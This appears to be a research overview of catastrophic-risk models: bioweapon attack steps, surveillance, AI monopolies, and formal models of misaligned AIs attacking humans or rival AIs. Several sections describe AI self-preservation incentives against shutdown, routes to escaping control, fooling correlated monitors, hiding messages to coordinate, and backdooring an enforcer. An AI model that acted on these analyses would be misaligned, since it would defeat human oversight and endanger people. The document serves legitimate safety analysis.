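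The number of difficult steps in an attack also affects who is likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) finds that a biological attack is most likely to come from powerful actors, despite the far greater number of weak ones, but that weak actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and an amateur has 30 percent. With ten steps, the state succeeds 35 percent of the time and the amateur about six times in a million, so even a thousand amateurs would be much less dangerous than one state. With two steps, the state succeeds 81 percent of the time and the amateur 9 percent, so a thousand amateurs would produce about 90 successes. An AI that removed a few steps, or guided amateurs through them, could therefore increase the overall danger and shift its main source from powerful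 actors to weak ones.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because attackers still face physical obstacles. They do not estimate how large these effects would be, and they assume that dangerous groups get access to capable AI.

### Has destruction been getting cheaper?

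The economist Robin Hanson, in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), says he has yet to see any data showing that technology is steadily empowering small groups, whether through guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become much more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heaviest weapons also need large support teams.

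Some small groups do adopt new weapons quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. But these figures don't measure the damage each attack did, so they are not enough to answer Hanson.

Hanson's point is a good reply to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way. It is less effective against Bostrom's hypothesis, which needs only one sufficiently bad discovery. Nobody could have predicted easy nukes from trends in bomb-making before somebody found them. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in an inert oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants might consider a planet-wide fire absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one. The fact that nature has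 not produced such a disaster by chance is not reassuring, because people who understand a subject can search directly for rare arrangements that would almost never arise by chance.

AI could speed up that search, but it could also speed up the search for protective technologies, so faster research does not by itself show that the world will become vulnerable.

### When the attackers are AIs

Sotos says that the E actors in his model could include machines able to end civilization. But an AI differs from a human attacker in ways that affect every term in the calculation.

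Sotos assumes that actors decide independently, but a company may run a million copies of one model. If 1,000 AIs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in a given year and decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is 63 percent. If they always behave alike, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, but all 1,000 would attack together. Real copies would probably fall between these cases, since they share their training but receive different instructions and information.

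The share of AIs willing to attack is also harder to guess than the share of people. Bostrom's residual is the tiny fraction of people, within a "recognizably human" range of motives, who will do almost anything. An AI's goals depend largely on its training, so good methods might leave almost no AIs willing to attack, while a shared flaw might affect most of them. Nielsen cautions that ideas such as "diverse motivations" may have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans.

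Members of the apocalyptic residual will destroy civilization even if they die with it, but AIs may not accept that sacrifice. A misaligned AI will usually want to survive, because it can't pursue its goals if it is destroyed. It would therefore usually destroy civilization only if the attack spared what it depends on. A nuclear war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would be close to suicide for most AIs. A plague would leave the machines intact, but an AI that relied on human workers to maintain them would soon be in trouble. If robots could do that work, the same plague might do the AI very little harm.

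There are exceptions. An AI might have a goal it could achieve by destroying itself, or might give up one copy to help the others. An aligned AI could also help a human member of the residual, since alignment, as used here, does not require the person in charge to have good intentions.

In some ways, an AI that could survive its own attack would be more worrying than people with apocalyptic motives. Bostrom observes that a devastating weapon in the hands of a few actors would not be so alarming if only one in a million would use it. It becomes alarming if using the weapon serves ordinary interests. For a misaligned AI with its own robots and power supply, removing humans might be a practical way to get resources or avoid shutdown. A few such AIs could then be as dangerous as thousands of people with apocalyptic motives. But threats might deter an AI that is trying to survive, while they would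 not deter someone ready to die.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a related "state of vulnerability." The world enters this state once a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, the access it would need to escape human control if something set it off. This can happen before the AI intends to escape, just as easy nukes would make the world vulnerable before anyone built a bomb.

### Restricting technology and watching people

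Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world. He rejects a complete halt to technological development as unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about giving up particularly dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a slightly lower price for nuclear energy is not worth making bombs easier to build. Nielsen objects that this approach leaves an incentive problem unsolved, because markets tend to undersupply safety that benefits everyone.

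Governments and companies could also restrict access to dangerous tools while letting people benefit from them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. AI companies can do something similar by running their models on their own computers and blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic uses a separate program to detect and stop answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei says this adds close to 5 percent to the cost of running some models, and he worries that competing companies will remove such filters to save money. Such restrictions also don't apply to people who download a model and run it themselves.

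Changing people's motives looks less promising. If a single attacker is enough, the residual would have to shrink to zero. In Bostrom's view, even halving it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, thousands or some number in between. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the residual's old size and its new one. If all orders of magnitude from one to 10,000 are equally likely, the chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

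That leaves policing and global governance, the remedies Bostrom thinks could work most generally. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when somebody does something suspicious. He estimates this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

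The more harm each attack can do, the larger the share of attackers police must stop. If police stopped 99 percent of the 8,000 attackers in the easy-nukes example, the remaining 80 would destroy about eight cities, which would be horrific but far below Bostrom's threshold. If a single successful attack could kill billions, even stopping 99.9 percent would not be enough, because eight attackers would remain. Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities would also require strong global governance, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

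A surveillance system would take years to build, and governments might have only days to respond once a danger became clear. They could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom recognizes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky, because a later government might put the system into full use. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that risk. The system would also rely on AI to watch everybody, so a misaligned AI could do great harm.

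Bostrom deliberately says little about the drawbacks of stronger government because he considers them well known. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. He warns that extreme cases make bad law, and that governments handle extreme scenarios particularly badly. His criticism means the case for a panopticon is incomplete until someone has estimated the risks on both sides, though it does not show that policing would fail. Making society more resilient to attacks might reduce the need for such intrusive measures.

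### A monopoly on advanced AI

Some people think the only realistic protection is a more drastic restriction, with one authority, perhaps a coalition of the United States and China, taking control of advanced AI before it spreads. Others could still use AI to develop medicines, for example, but only through systems that the authority monitored. They argue that AI may be able to design cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, and that the cost of training a system with a given level of ability falls quickly. Mutual deterrence might restrain two or three governments, but it becomes less reliable as the number of actors grows. An attacker could also choose whichever weapon defenders had neglected, so defenders would have to prepare for every possible one.

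This argument is strongest if there is no adequate defense against at least one cheap weapon. If no such weapon exists, or if defenses arrive in time, the monopoly would take away a great deal of freedom and add little safety.

The obvious objection is that an authority able to stop everyone else from building advanced AI could also dominate them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leading superpower in an AI race could eventually neutralize its rivals with little loss to itself and maintain an "unassailable world order." Bostrom grants that a dominant superpower could in theory stabilize a vulnerable world, but he warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

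Defenders of the monopoly reply that AI could create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could let most people live very well by giving away a small part of what they controlled. They add that less generous rulers could not easily push the generous ones aside if both had devastating weapons. This protection is weak because it assumes that some rulers are generous and stay in power, and because it relies on threats of the same destruction that the monopoly is supposed to prevent. Even if most people lived well, they would have no political power and so no remedy if the rulers changed their minds. If the monopoly's own AI were misaligned, there might be no other AI strong enough to resist it.

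Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous wider access is. If wider access brings a 1 percent chance of devastation each year, the chance over a century is 63 percent, and a considerable risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to avoid it. If the yearly chance is 0.01 percent, the chance over a century is about 1 percent, and the monopoly could easily be the greater danger.

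## Uncoordinated misaligned AIs: is one attacker enough?

The case for a monopoly on advanced AI depends on how dangerous it would be for many groups to have it. People who expect great danger often argue that a single attacker would be enough. Most AIs might be harmless, and the misaligned ones might never cooperate, but one of them could still cause a catastrophe by itself. The argument has four premises:

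1. At least one AI would gain from attacking people.
2. That AI has the means to attack successfully.
3. No other AI stops it in time.
4. The harm reaches everyone.

The offense-defense balance most directly affects whether an AI has the means to attack and whether anyone can stop it. Whether the AI has a reason to attack depends more on what it wants and what it expects people to do.

### Would any AI gain from attacking?

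Unlike Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, a misaligned AI could have an ordinary incentive to attack, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives a formula for one. An AI earns a reward r in each period that it runs, and people shut it down with probability s per period. A reward one period later is worth γ times as much to the AI as a reward now, where γ is close to 1 if the AI is patient. If it cooperates, the expected value of its future is

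r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

If it attacks, it pays a one-time cost C, misses one period's reward and then runs forever, which is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period, cooperating is worth about 50r and attacking is worth 99r − C. The AI gains from attacking if C is less than about 49r. If people would never shut it down, cooperating is worth 100r, and the AI has no reason to attack even if C is zero.

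The formula assumes that an attack always succeeds. If the AI is destroyed when its attack fails, and the cost C is zero, it needs at least a 51 percent chance of success. But if people are 10 percent likely to shut it down in each period, a 9 percent chance is enough. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon might therefore attack even if it would probably fail.

Other AIs also affect whether attacking people is worthwhile. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of destroying the AI in each period, whether or not it attacks people, the most reward it should give up to escape human control falls from 49 periods' worth to about 16. With a 10 percent chance, attacking people isn't worthwhile even if the AI gives up nothing to do it, because it probably won't last long enough to benefit. Rivals may instead make attacking more worthwhile if overpowering people would help the AI against them,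 for instance by giving it chip factories and power stations.

Most AIs might have no such incentive, but a large population needs to contain only one that does. This is the "more draws" argument, which came up in a debate over whether Western countries should combine their work on AGI in a single project. It borrows Bostrom's urn. Each new AGI is a ball, some of the balls are misaligned, and more projects draw more balls. If each of n AIs has an independent probability p of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of them is misaligned is

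1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 AIs independently has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 64 percent. A larger population can also look reassuring, because it raises the chance that at least one AI is aligned. Adding AIs is bad only if a misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent.

Opponents of a single project reply that one good project might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AIs and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AIs. But companies may not want to give competitors such a valuable method, and very few people might be able to check that it works.

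The number of projects is also a poor guide to the number of draws. A single project that trains 20 models one after another takes as many draws as 20 projects that train one each. But the single project could stop to inspect each model before training the next, which is hard to do when projects are racing each other.

Not every misaligned AI is a successful attacker, either. Suppose half of them would gain from attacking, half of those have the means, and other AIs stop four in five of those. Then p falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the chance of at least one successful attacker among 20 AIs is about 5 percent. With 1,000 AIs, it would be 92 percent.

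### When AIs share the same flaws

All these figures assume that whether one AI is misaligned is independent of whether the others are, which is unlikely if companies train them in similar ways. The table shows three cases in which each of 20 AIs has a 5 percent chance overall of being misaligned. In the middle case, there is a 10 percent chance that a shared training method has a serious flaw. If it does, each AI has a 41 percent chance of being misaligned, compared with 1 percent if the method is sound.

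| | Chance that at least one is misaligned | Average number misaligned, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Partly shared flaws | 26% | 3.8 |
| All alike | 5% | 20 |

Shared flaws make it less likely that any AI is misaligned, but if one is, fewer aligned AIs are available to oppose it.

Some evidence suggests that models from different companies fail in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible causes include overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar designs. Some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure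 Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured similarity between models can change drastically with the choice of models and questions, and with how much similarity one would expect from independent models. Independent models may make the same mistakes on hard questions, just as two students who have never met will probably both miss the hardest question on an exam. Models' wrong forecasts are also only indirect evidence about their goals.

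Still, more companies would not necessarily mean more independent draws. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would all use similar methods and data.

### Can one weak point defeat the whole defense?

An AI that is one of many equals controls only a fraction of the world's resources, so it has the means to cause a catastrophe only if some form of attack takes far fewer resources than the defense against it. Attackers can choose which form to use. An extreme version of this argument, which some writers call the "single domain theorem", is that if winning in just one domain, such as hacking, biology or persuasion, is sufficient for a takeover, then an AI that can win there can take over, however strong the defenses are in other domains.

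Suppose defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping an attack in each of three domains, and a 70 percent chance in a fourth. An AI that attacks in all four has a 32 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the defenders spend heavily to make the three strong domains perfect, that chance falls only to 30 percent.

This argument is not conclusive, because it assumes that winning in one domain is enough, which is its most doubtful part. Releasing a plague might kill billions of people without giving the AI control. An AI that wanted control might also have to keep power stations running, protect its computers and defeat armies, which would take success in several domains.

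The argument challenges what security experts call the Swiss cheese model. In this model, each layer of defense has holes, but an attack fails unless it finds a hole in every layer. If three independent layers each stop 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. This works only if an attacker has to pass through the layers one after another. An AI might instead go around them, for example by abandoning a well-guarded computer network and persuading a laboratory worker to help it.

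Layers of defense are therefore most useful if they cover every route. Control over the computers an AI runs on, for example, would limit it whether it attacked by hacking or with a biological weapon. Layers also help if an attack takes many steps. An AI might have to escape from the company that trained it, persuade somebody to copy it onto a military computer, launch a weapon and threaten to launch more. Defenders could stop it at any of these steps.

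Defenders must also avoid using the same defense several times over. Three AI monitors that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they share every blind spot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore recommends measuring how similarly models behave, since the fact that two monitors come from different companies is weak evidence that they will fail under different conditions.

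### Would other AIs stop the attack?

Other AIs would have good reason to defend themselves, but doing so would not necessarily protect people. AIs may be much harder to destroy than people, since an AI can keep backup copies in many places and restart from any of them. People have no backups, and they need air, food and water to stay alive. An attacker can also coerce people by threatening their families. Even heavy protection can fail. Assassins have killed four of the 45 people who have served as US president, although none since 1963.

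Deterrence between misaligned AIs can be stable without protecting people. Two such AIs might leave each other alone because each could destroy the other's data centers. If one of them starts covering farmland with solar panels, people will begin to starve, but the other AI will have lost nothing and may want some farmland too.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* makes a similar point about property. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares created to accompany their book warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen, so nobody refuses to do business with him. In the same way, AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything people own.

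The blogger Guive disagrees in *The case for AI property rights*. The other 49 US states could easily take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterward, and the economy would collapse. AIs that took everything from humans would have a similar reason to worry that some of them would be next. Property rights can also protect members who are much less capable than others. For example, Amazon doesn't seize the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than he is.

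Whether the hen or the ice cream seller is the better comparison depends largely on how AIs come to power. Guive's argument is strongest if many kinds of AI gradually join an economy they share with people. Guive accepts that a powerful society of AIs that suddenly encountered humans would be more likely to take their property. Guive thinks the most plausible historical example of this is 19th-century Tasmania, where European colonists shared no legal system with the inhabitants and took everything they had. Even in a shared economy, AIs might find it easy to agree on a rule that protects only AIs, especially once people have no work to offer.

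### The attacker's dilemma

AIs that care nothing for people might still attack an AI that had made itself vulnerable by attacking people. Suppose two AIs have ten units of resources each, and one spends four attacking people. Until it gains something from the attack, it has six units against its rival's ten, a disadvantage of about 1.7 to one. The rival can defeat it if that takes a 1.5-to-one advantage, but not if it takes three to one. Strong defenses between AIs can therefore make people less safe, because the other AIs are less able to defeat one that attacks people.

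A rival may not need to defeat the attacker to deter it. Punishment might be enough, if somebody notices the attack in time. When an attacker has to stay hidden, defenders may need to notice only one of its steps. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is only 35 percent. Some security writers call this the "attacker's dilemma," in contrast to the common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need to succeed only once.

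Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* defines a "covert adversary" as one who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. The paper studies people who want to calculate something together without revealing their private information to each other. Their protocol must catch cheating with a probability of at least ε, the deterrence factor, and must almost never accuse an honest participant. In one method, a participant who has to supply an encrypted circuit sends two copies, and the other participant opens one at random to inspect it. A participant who has tampered with one copy has a 50 percent chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are inspected, ε rises to 90 percent.

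Whether this deters an attacker depends on the stakes. If an undetected attack gains G, and a detected one gains nothing and brings a punishment of L, attacking pays only if

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

At ε = 0.5, the gain G has to be larger than the punishment L. At ε = 0.9, it has to be more than nine times as large. These thresholds hold only if detection stops the attack. If a detected attack still succeeds, the condition for attacking becomes G > ε × L, and at ε = 0.9 a gain just over 0.9 times the punishment is enough. Aumann and Lindell define both kinds of security, and the difference matters for a plague. Identifying the attacker a week after the release would not bring back the dead, and if the attack had destroyed everyone able to retaliate, L would be zero.

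It can also be hard to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender with several possible attackers and unreliable evidence about which one is guilty. The defender wants to retaliate, but only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely.

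For example, if five AIs are equally likely to be behind an attack, each has a 20 percent chance of being responsible. If one becomes four times as likely to attack as each of the others, its chance of being responsible rises to 50 percent and theirs falls to 12.5 percent. A defender that retaliates only against AIs with more than a 15 percent chance of being responsible will no longer punish the other four. A single reckless AI can therefore encourage several cautious ones to attack, even if none of them communicate.

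In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that turned out to be the work of two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. Baliga and colleagues find that better detection can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to trace, because the defender then hesitates to punish anyone.

A superintelligence might escape the dilemma. It could build factories underground or in space, where its rivals couldn't monitor them, and strike with a weapon nobody else had thought of. If it kept backup copies out of reach, retaliation might not matter much to it. This is a strong reason to doubt that human inspectors would be enough. The argument is weaker if the attacker's rivals are also superintelligent, since they could be just as inventive in searching for hidden factories. But hiding a factory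 may be easier than finding one, even for equally capable AIs.

### How far would the harm spread?

An AI could steal a lot of money or seize a company's data centers without endangering most people. To harm everyone, an attack would have to spread by itself like a disease, damage something that nearly everyone depends on, such as food production, or work through threats. An AI that had killed the people in one city might be able to make other cities obey, so taking control of humanity could require much less destruction than killing everyone would.

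The argument also doesn't need the harm to reach everyone. An attack that killed 100 million people would be a catastrophe even if everyone else was safe. Smaller harms can add up too. Several misaligned AIs might each take part of the world's farmland and electricity and together leave too little for people, and rivalry might make each take more.

### Would the misaligned AIs join forces?

In the cases so far, the misaligned AIs act separately. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden said he expects that if there are several superintelligences and all are misaligned, they will work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils." Another participant, GideonF, questioned this. If there are three AIs, one might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of everything humanity could ever reach in space, instead of joining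 the other two for a third of it. It should then side with people if that plan is at least 42 percent as likely to succeed as the AIs' joint attack.

Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal, and that the superintelligence would betray them as soon as it no longer needed their help. If they asked it for tools to check that it was keeping its word, he said, it would design the tools to mislead them. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs was not certain, but he doubted that humanity would credibly offer an AI so much of the future.

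Giving AIs legal rights might reduce the risk of conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. An AI with something to lose would have more reason to keep the peace. But a court can enforce a contract only against parties it has some power over, so the proposal would help most before any AI was strong enough to ignore the court.

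AIs would also have to trust one another, but they might find this easier than trusting people. According to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, they might inspect one another's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. The essay's main argument is that powerful rivals negotiate with each other faster and more often than with anyone weaker. For example, a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other may find that they have already discussed its offers and reached a better deal without it.

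One critic of the essay answered that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that native peoples often took sides, with some gaining from it at least for a time. The critic thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. So the strong don't always unite against the weak, but this is not very comforting, since the colonized rarely ended up better off than before.

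Another critic pointed out that engineers can make conspiracies harder by having an AI answer each request separately and then erasing its memory, so that it would not know who had asked or what it had done a moment earlier. This might work for checking a building's design, but it is less suitable for an AI that has to run a company for months.

Guive also doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties may fail to reach an agreement if they have secrets to keep or can't commit to future actions. Sharing code might not solve this, because an AI's neural network is opaque even to the AI itself. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues, in "What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?", that AIs smart enough to matter would probably overcome such problems, particularly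 when people were close to building an aligned superintelligence, since that would be the misaligned AIs' last chance to take anything for themselves.

How much misaligned AIs need one another depends on the offense-defense balance. Suppose there are five, all equally strong. If any one of them can overpower people alone, it doesn't need partners, and each has a reason to act before the others do. If better defenses mean that it takes three, each AI needs two allies who might betray it, and can expect only a third of the gains. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping the agreement, all three will keep it 51 percent of the time. If it takes all five, the chance falls to 33 percent. AIs that share their training might be more likely to keep an agreement.

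Strong defenses can therefore protect people from a lone attacker while giving misaligned AIs more reason to form a coalition. People may also depend on those same AIs to build the defenses. Demski warned that if all the best AIs belonged to a coalition, they could fail to build the defenses that would stop them, or build them poorly. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking human experts to list the most promising defenses independently and treating any good idea missing from the AIs' list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought this might work if everyone at the company already distrusted its AI, but not if its leaders believed the AI was on their side.

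## Head starts: when the first AI to attack wins

Rival AIs are unlikely to appear on the same day. The first might be able to disable the others before they can protect themselves, so a world with many AI projects could end up with one dominant AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this danger in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They measure everything in time, so more computing power, for example, counts as needing fewer days to prepare an attack.

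### The lag-attack-defense model

The simplest version has two power-seeking AGIs. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not completed a defense and does nothing to one that has. Four lengths of time matter:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- **Lag time (LT)** is how long after the first AGI's takeoff begins the second one's begins.
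- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defense time (DT)** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defense.

Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AGI starts later, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds if it comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

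Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

If this is true, the first AGI disables the second and the world becomes unipolar. If not, both survive.

Takeoff time cancels out because the model assumes it delays both AIs equally. If the second AI's takeoff is longer, the difference adds to its lag. For example, if its developers spend 30 more days making it safe before they let it act, a misaligned rival will have 30 more days to attack before the second AI's defense is ready.

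A lag helps the attacker even when defense is as quick as attack. If each takes 20 days and the second AI is one day behind, its defense is ready one day too late. To survive, it must be able to defend itself faster than its rival can attack, by more than the length of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this a bias toward offense, but the advantage comes from the head start, not from the offense-defense balance, which in this model is the comparison between AT and DT. With a long enough lead, the first AI can win even if defense is much quicker than attack.

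### Putting numbers into the model

Nobody knows what these times will be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use the model with probabilities. The first AI is certain to win if defense takes longer than attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack time, since the attack then comes before the second AI has finished its takeoff. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defense time about half the attack time might reasonably be 92 percent confident that at least one of these conditions is true. The first AI could also win in some cases where neither is true. If an attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and defense takes five, the attack comes one day before the defense is ready.

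They also calculate the chance of a single winner when each time follows a bell curve. The table gives two of their examples, with the units assumed to be days. The standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty, appears after each average.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defense time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 100% |

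In the first example, the defense is ready 12 days before the attack on average. The combined uncertainty is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the attack rarely comes first. In the second, the attack comes 57 days before the defense is ready.

The answers are so clear partly because the uncertainties are small. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times in the first example were ten days instead of three, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.3 percent to about 20 percent. Anyone very unsure about these times should also be unsure who would win.

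Another example shows why access to resources matters. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The attack succeeds by one day, because the defense would not be ready until day 101. If computing power is scarce, so that attack and defense both take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defense is ready after 51 + 75 = 126, and the second AI survives.

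Scarcity helps here because it adds more days to the attack than to the defense and leaves the lag unchanged. It would not help if defense took longer than attack even without the lag. The same reasoning suggests that faster AIs could be more dangerous, because a lag of a few weeks matters more when an attack takes days instead of months. If both AIs worked ten times as fast, the attack would take ten days and the defense would not be ready until day 56. However, AI might also shorten the lag by helping developers catch up.

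### When the first AI would hold back

So far, the first AI attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an AI that attacks only if it expects to benefit. Let p be the probability it gives to winning, and let V, F and N be how much it values winning, attacking and failing, and not attacking. It attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI and not attacking is worth 60. If a failed attack would leave it with 50, it will attack if it has more than a 20 percent chance of winning. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs more than a 60 percent chance. But if failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of winning is enough.

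If an attack fails, the AI that was attacked might retaliate, refuse to trade or fight a long war. These threats do much less to deter a confident attacker. An AI that was 92 percent sure of winning would hold back only if it stood to lose at least 11.5 times as much by failing as it would gain by winning.

The second AI should nearly always defend, since being disabled is far worse than wasting resources on an unnecessary defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack and defenders almost always defend, unless failed attacks carry a substantial penalty.

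An AI might also hold back if it does not know whether it is first. An attack by the second AI succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, because the lag now delays the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 20 and the lag is 15. The first AI can win by attacking, since 30 is less than 35, but the second cannot, since 45 is more than 20. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be first or second therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacks. If it turns out to be second, the attack will also have taken time it could have spent on defense. Keeping AIs uncertain about whether they are first could make all of them more cautious.

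### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions?

The simple model assumes that there are only two AIs, which interact once and cannot bargain, and that the outcome is certain once the times are known. Changing these assumptions does not always favor the same side.

With more than two AIs, a single winner is less likely, because the first to attack has to disable every rival before any of them completes a defense. If it has an independent 90 percent chance against each, it will defeat all of them 59 percent of the time when there are five rivals and 12 percent of the time when there are 20. It may also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all the rivals have the same flaw, one attack might disable them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in having different kinds of AI, though they recognize that this could make it harder to align them all with a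 single method.

Allowing more than one round makes a single winner more likely. In the model, a completed defense works forever, but in reality attackers can try again and defenses can become outdated. An attacker with an independent 10 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if nobody disables it first.

Bargaining would make it more likely that several AIs survive if they could trust one another to keep agreements. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt they could, because the first AI could accept concessions and then attack anyway. Their suggestion that AIs should know less about their rivals' abilities also depends on the AIs not bargaining, because secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

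The claim that takeoff does not matter depends on outcomes being certain. Bostrom describes two projects six months apart. Each takes nine months to build an AI that mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence after 12 months, while its rival does not reach even the first stage until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the simple model, how much stronger the leader is makes no difference if the attack, defense and lag times stay the same. But if a much stronger attacker can break through a completed defense, the shape of the takeoff does matter, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept.

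With any of these changes, long lags and slow defenses still help the first AI. But the model only covers AIs disabling one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend using it for a conflict between AIs and humanity, which they think would look more like a conventional war.

### How strong offense could leave only one AI

If attack is faster than defense, the first AI to attack wins, however short its lead. Strong offense might therefore produce a single ruler instead of a long war among many AIs. People's safety would then depend mainly on whether that AI was aligned and who controlled it, because there would be no other AIs of comparable strength to protect them.

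Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a provisional case for expecting this. They rely partly on the finding that hacking favors attackers when both sides invest little. But advanced AIs could invest heavily, and heavy investment eventually favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model.

People also disagree about how much a lead is worth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI capabilities grow explosively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the opposing view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. If so, the first AI might need a long time to build enough, which would give its rivals a chance to catch up. Rivals could also catch up faster by stealing the leader's model.

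The belief that the leader will win can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence. In a case it calls "preemption," both keep racing even though they accept that racing will probably end in ruin, because each is more afraid that the other will get there first.

### Would many AIs be safer than one?

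Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to make a single winner less likely because they think people would be safer with many AIs. In their thought experiment, each AGI has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but they suggest that people might still survive if a "critical mass" of AIs were on humanity's side.

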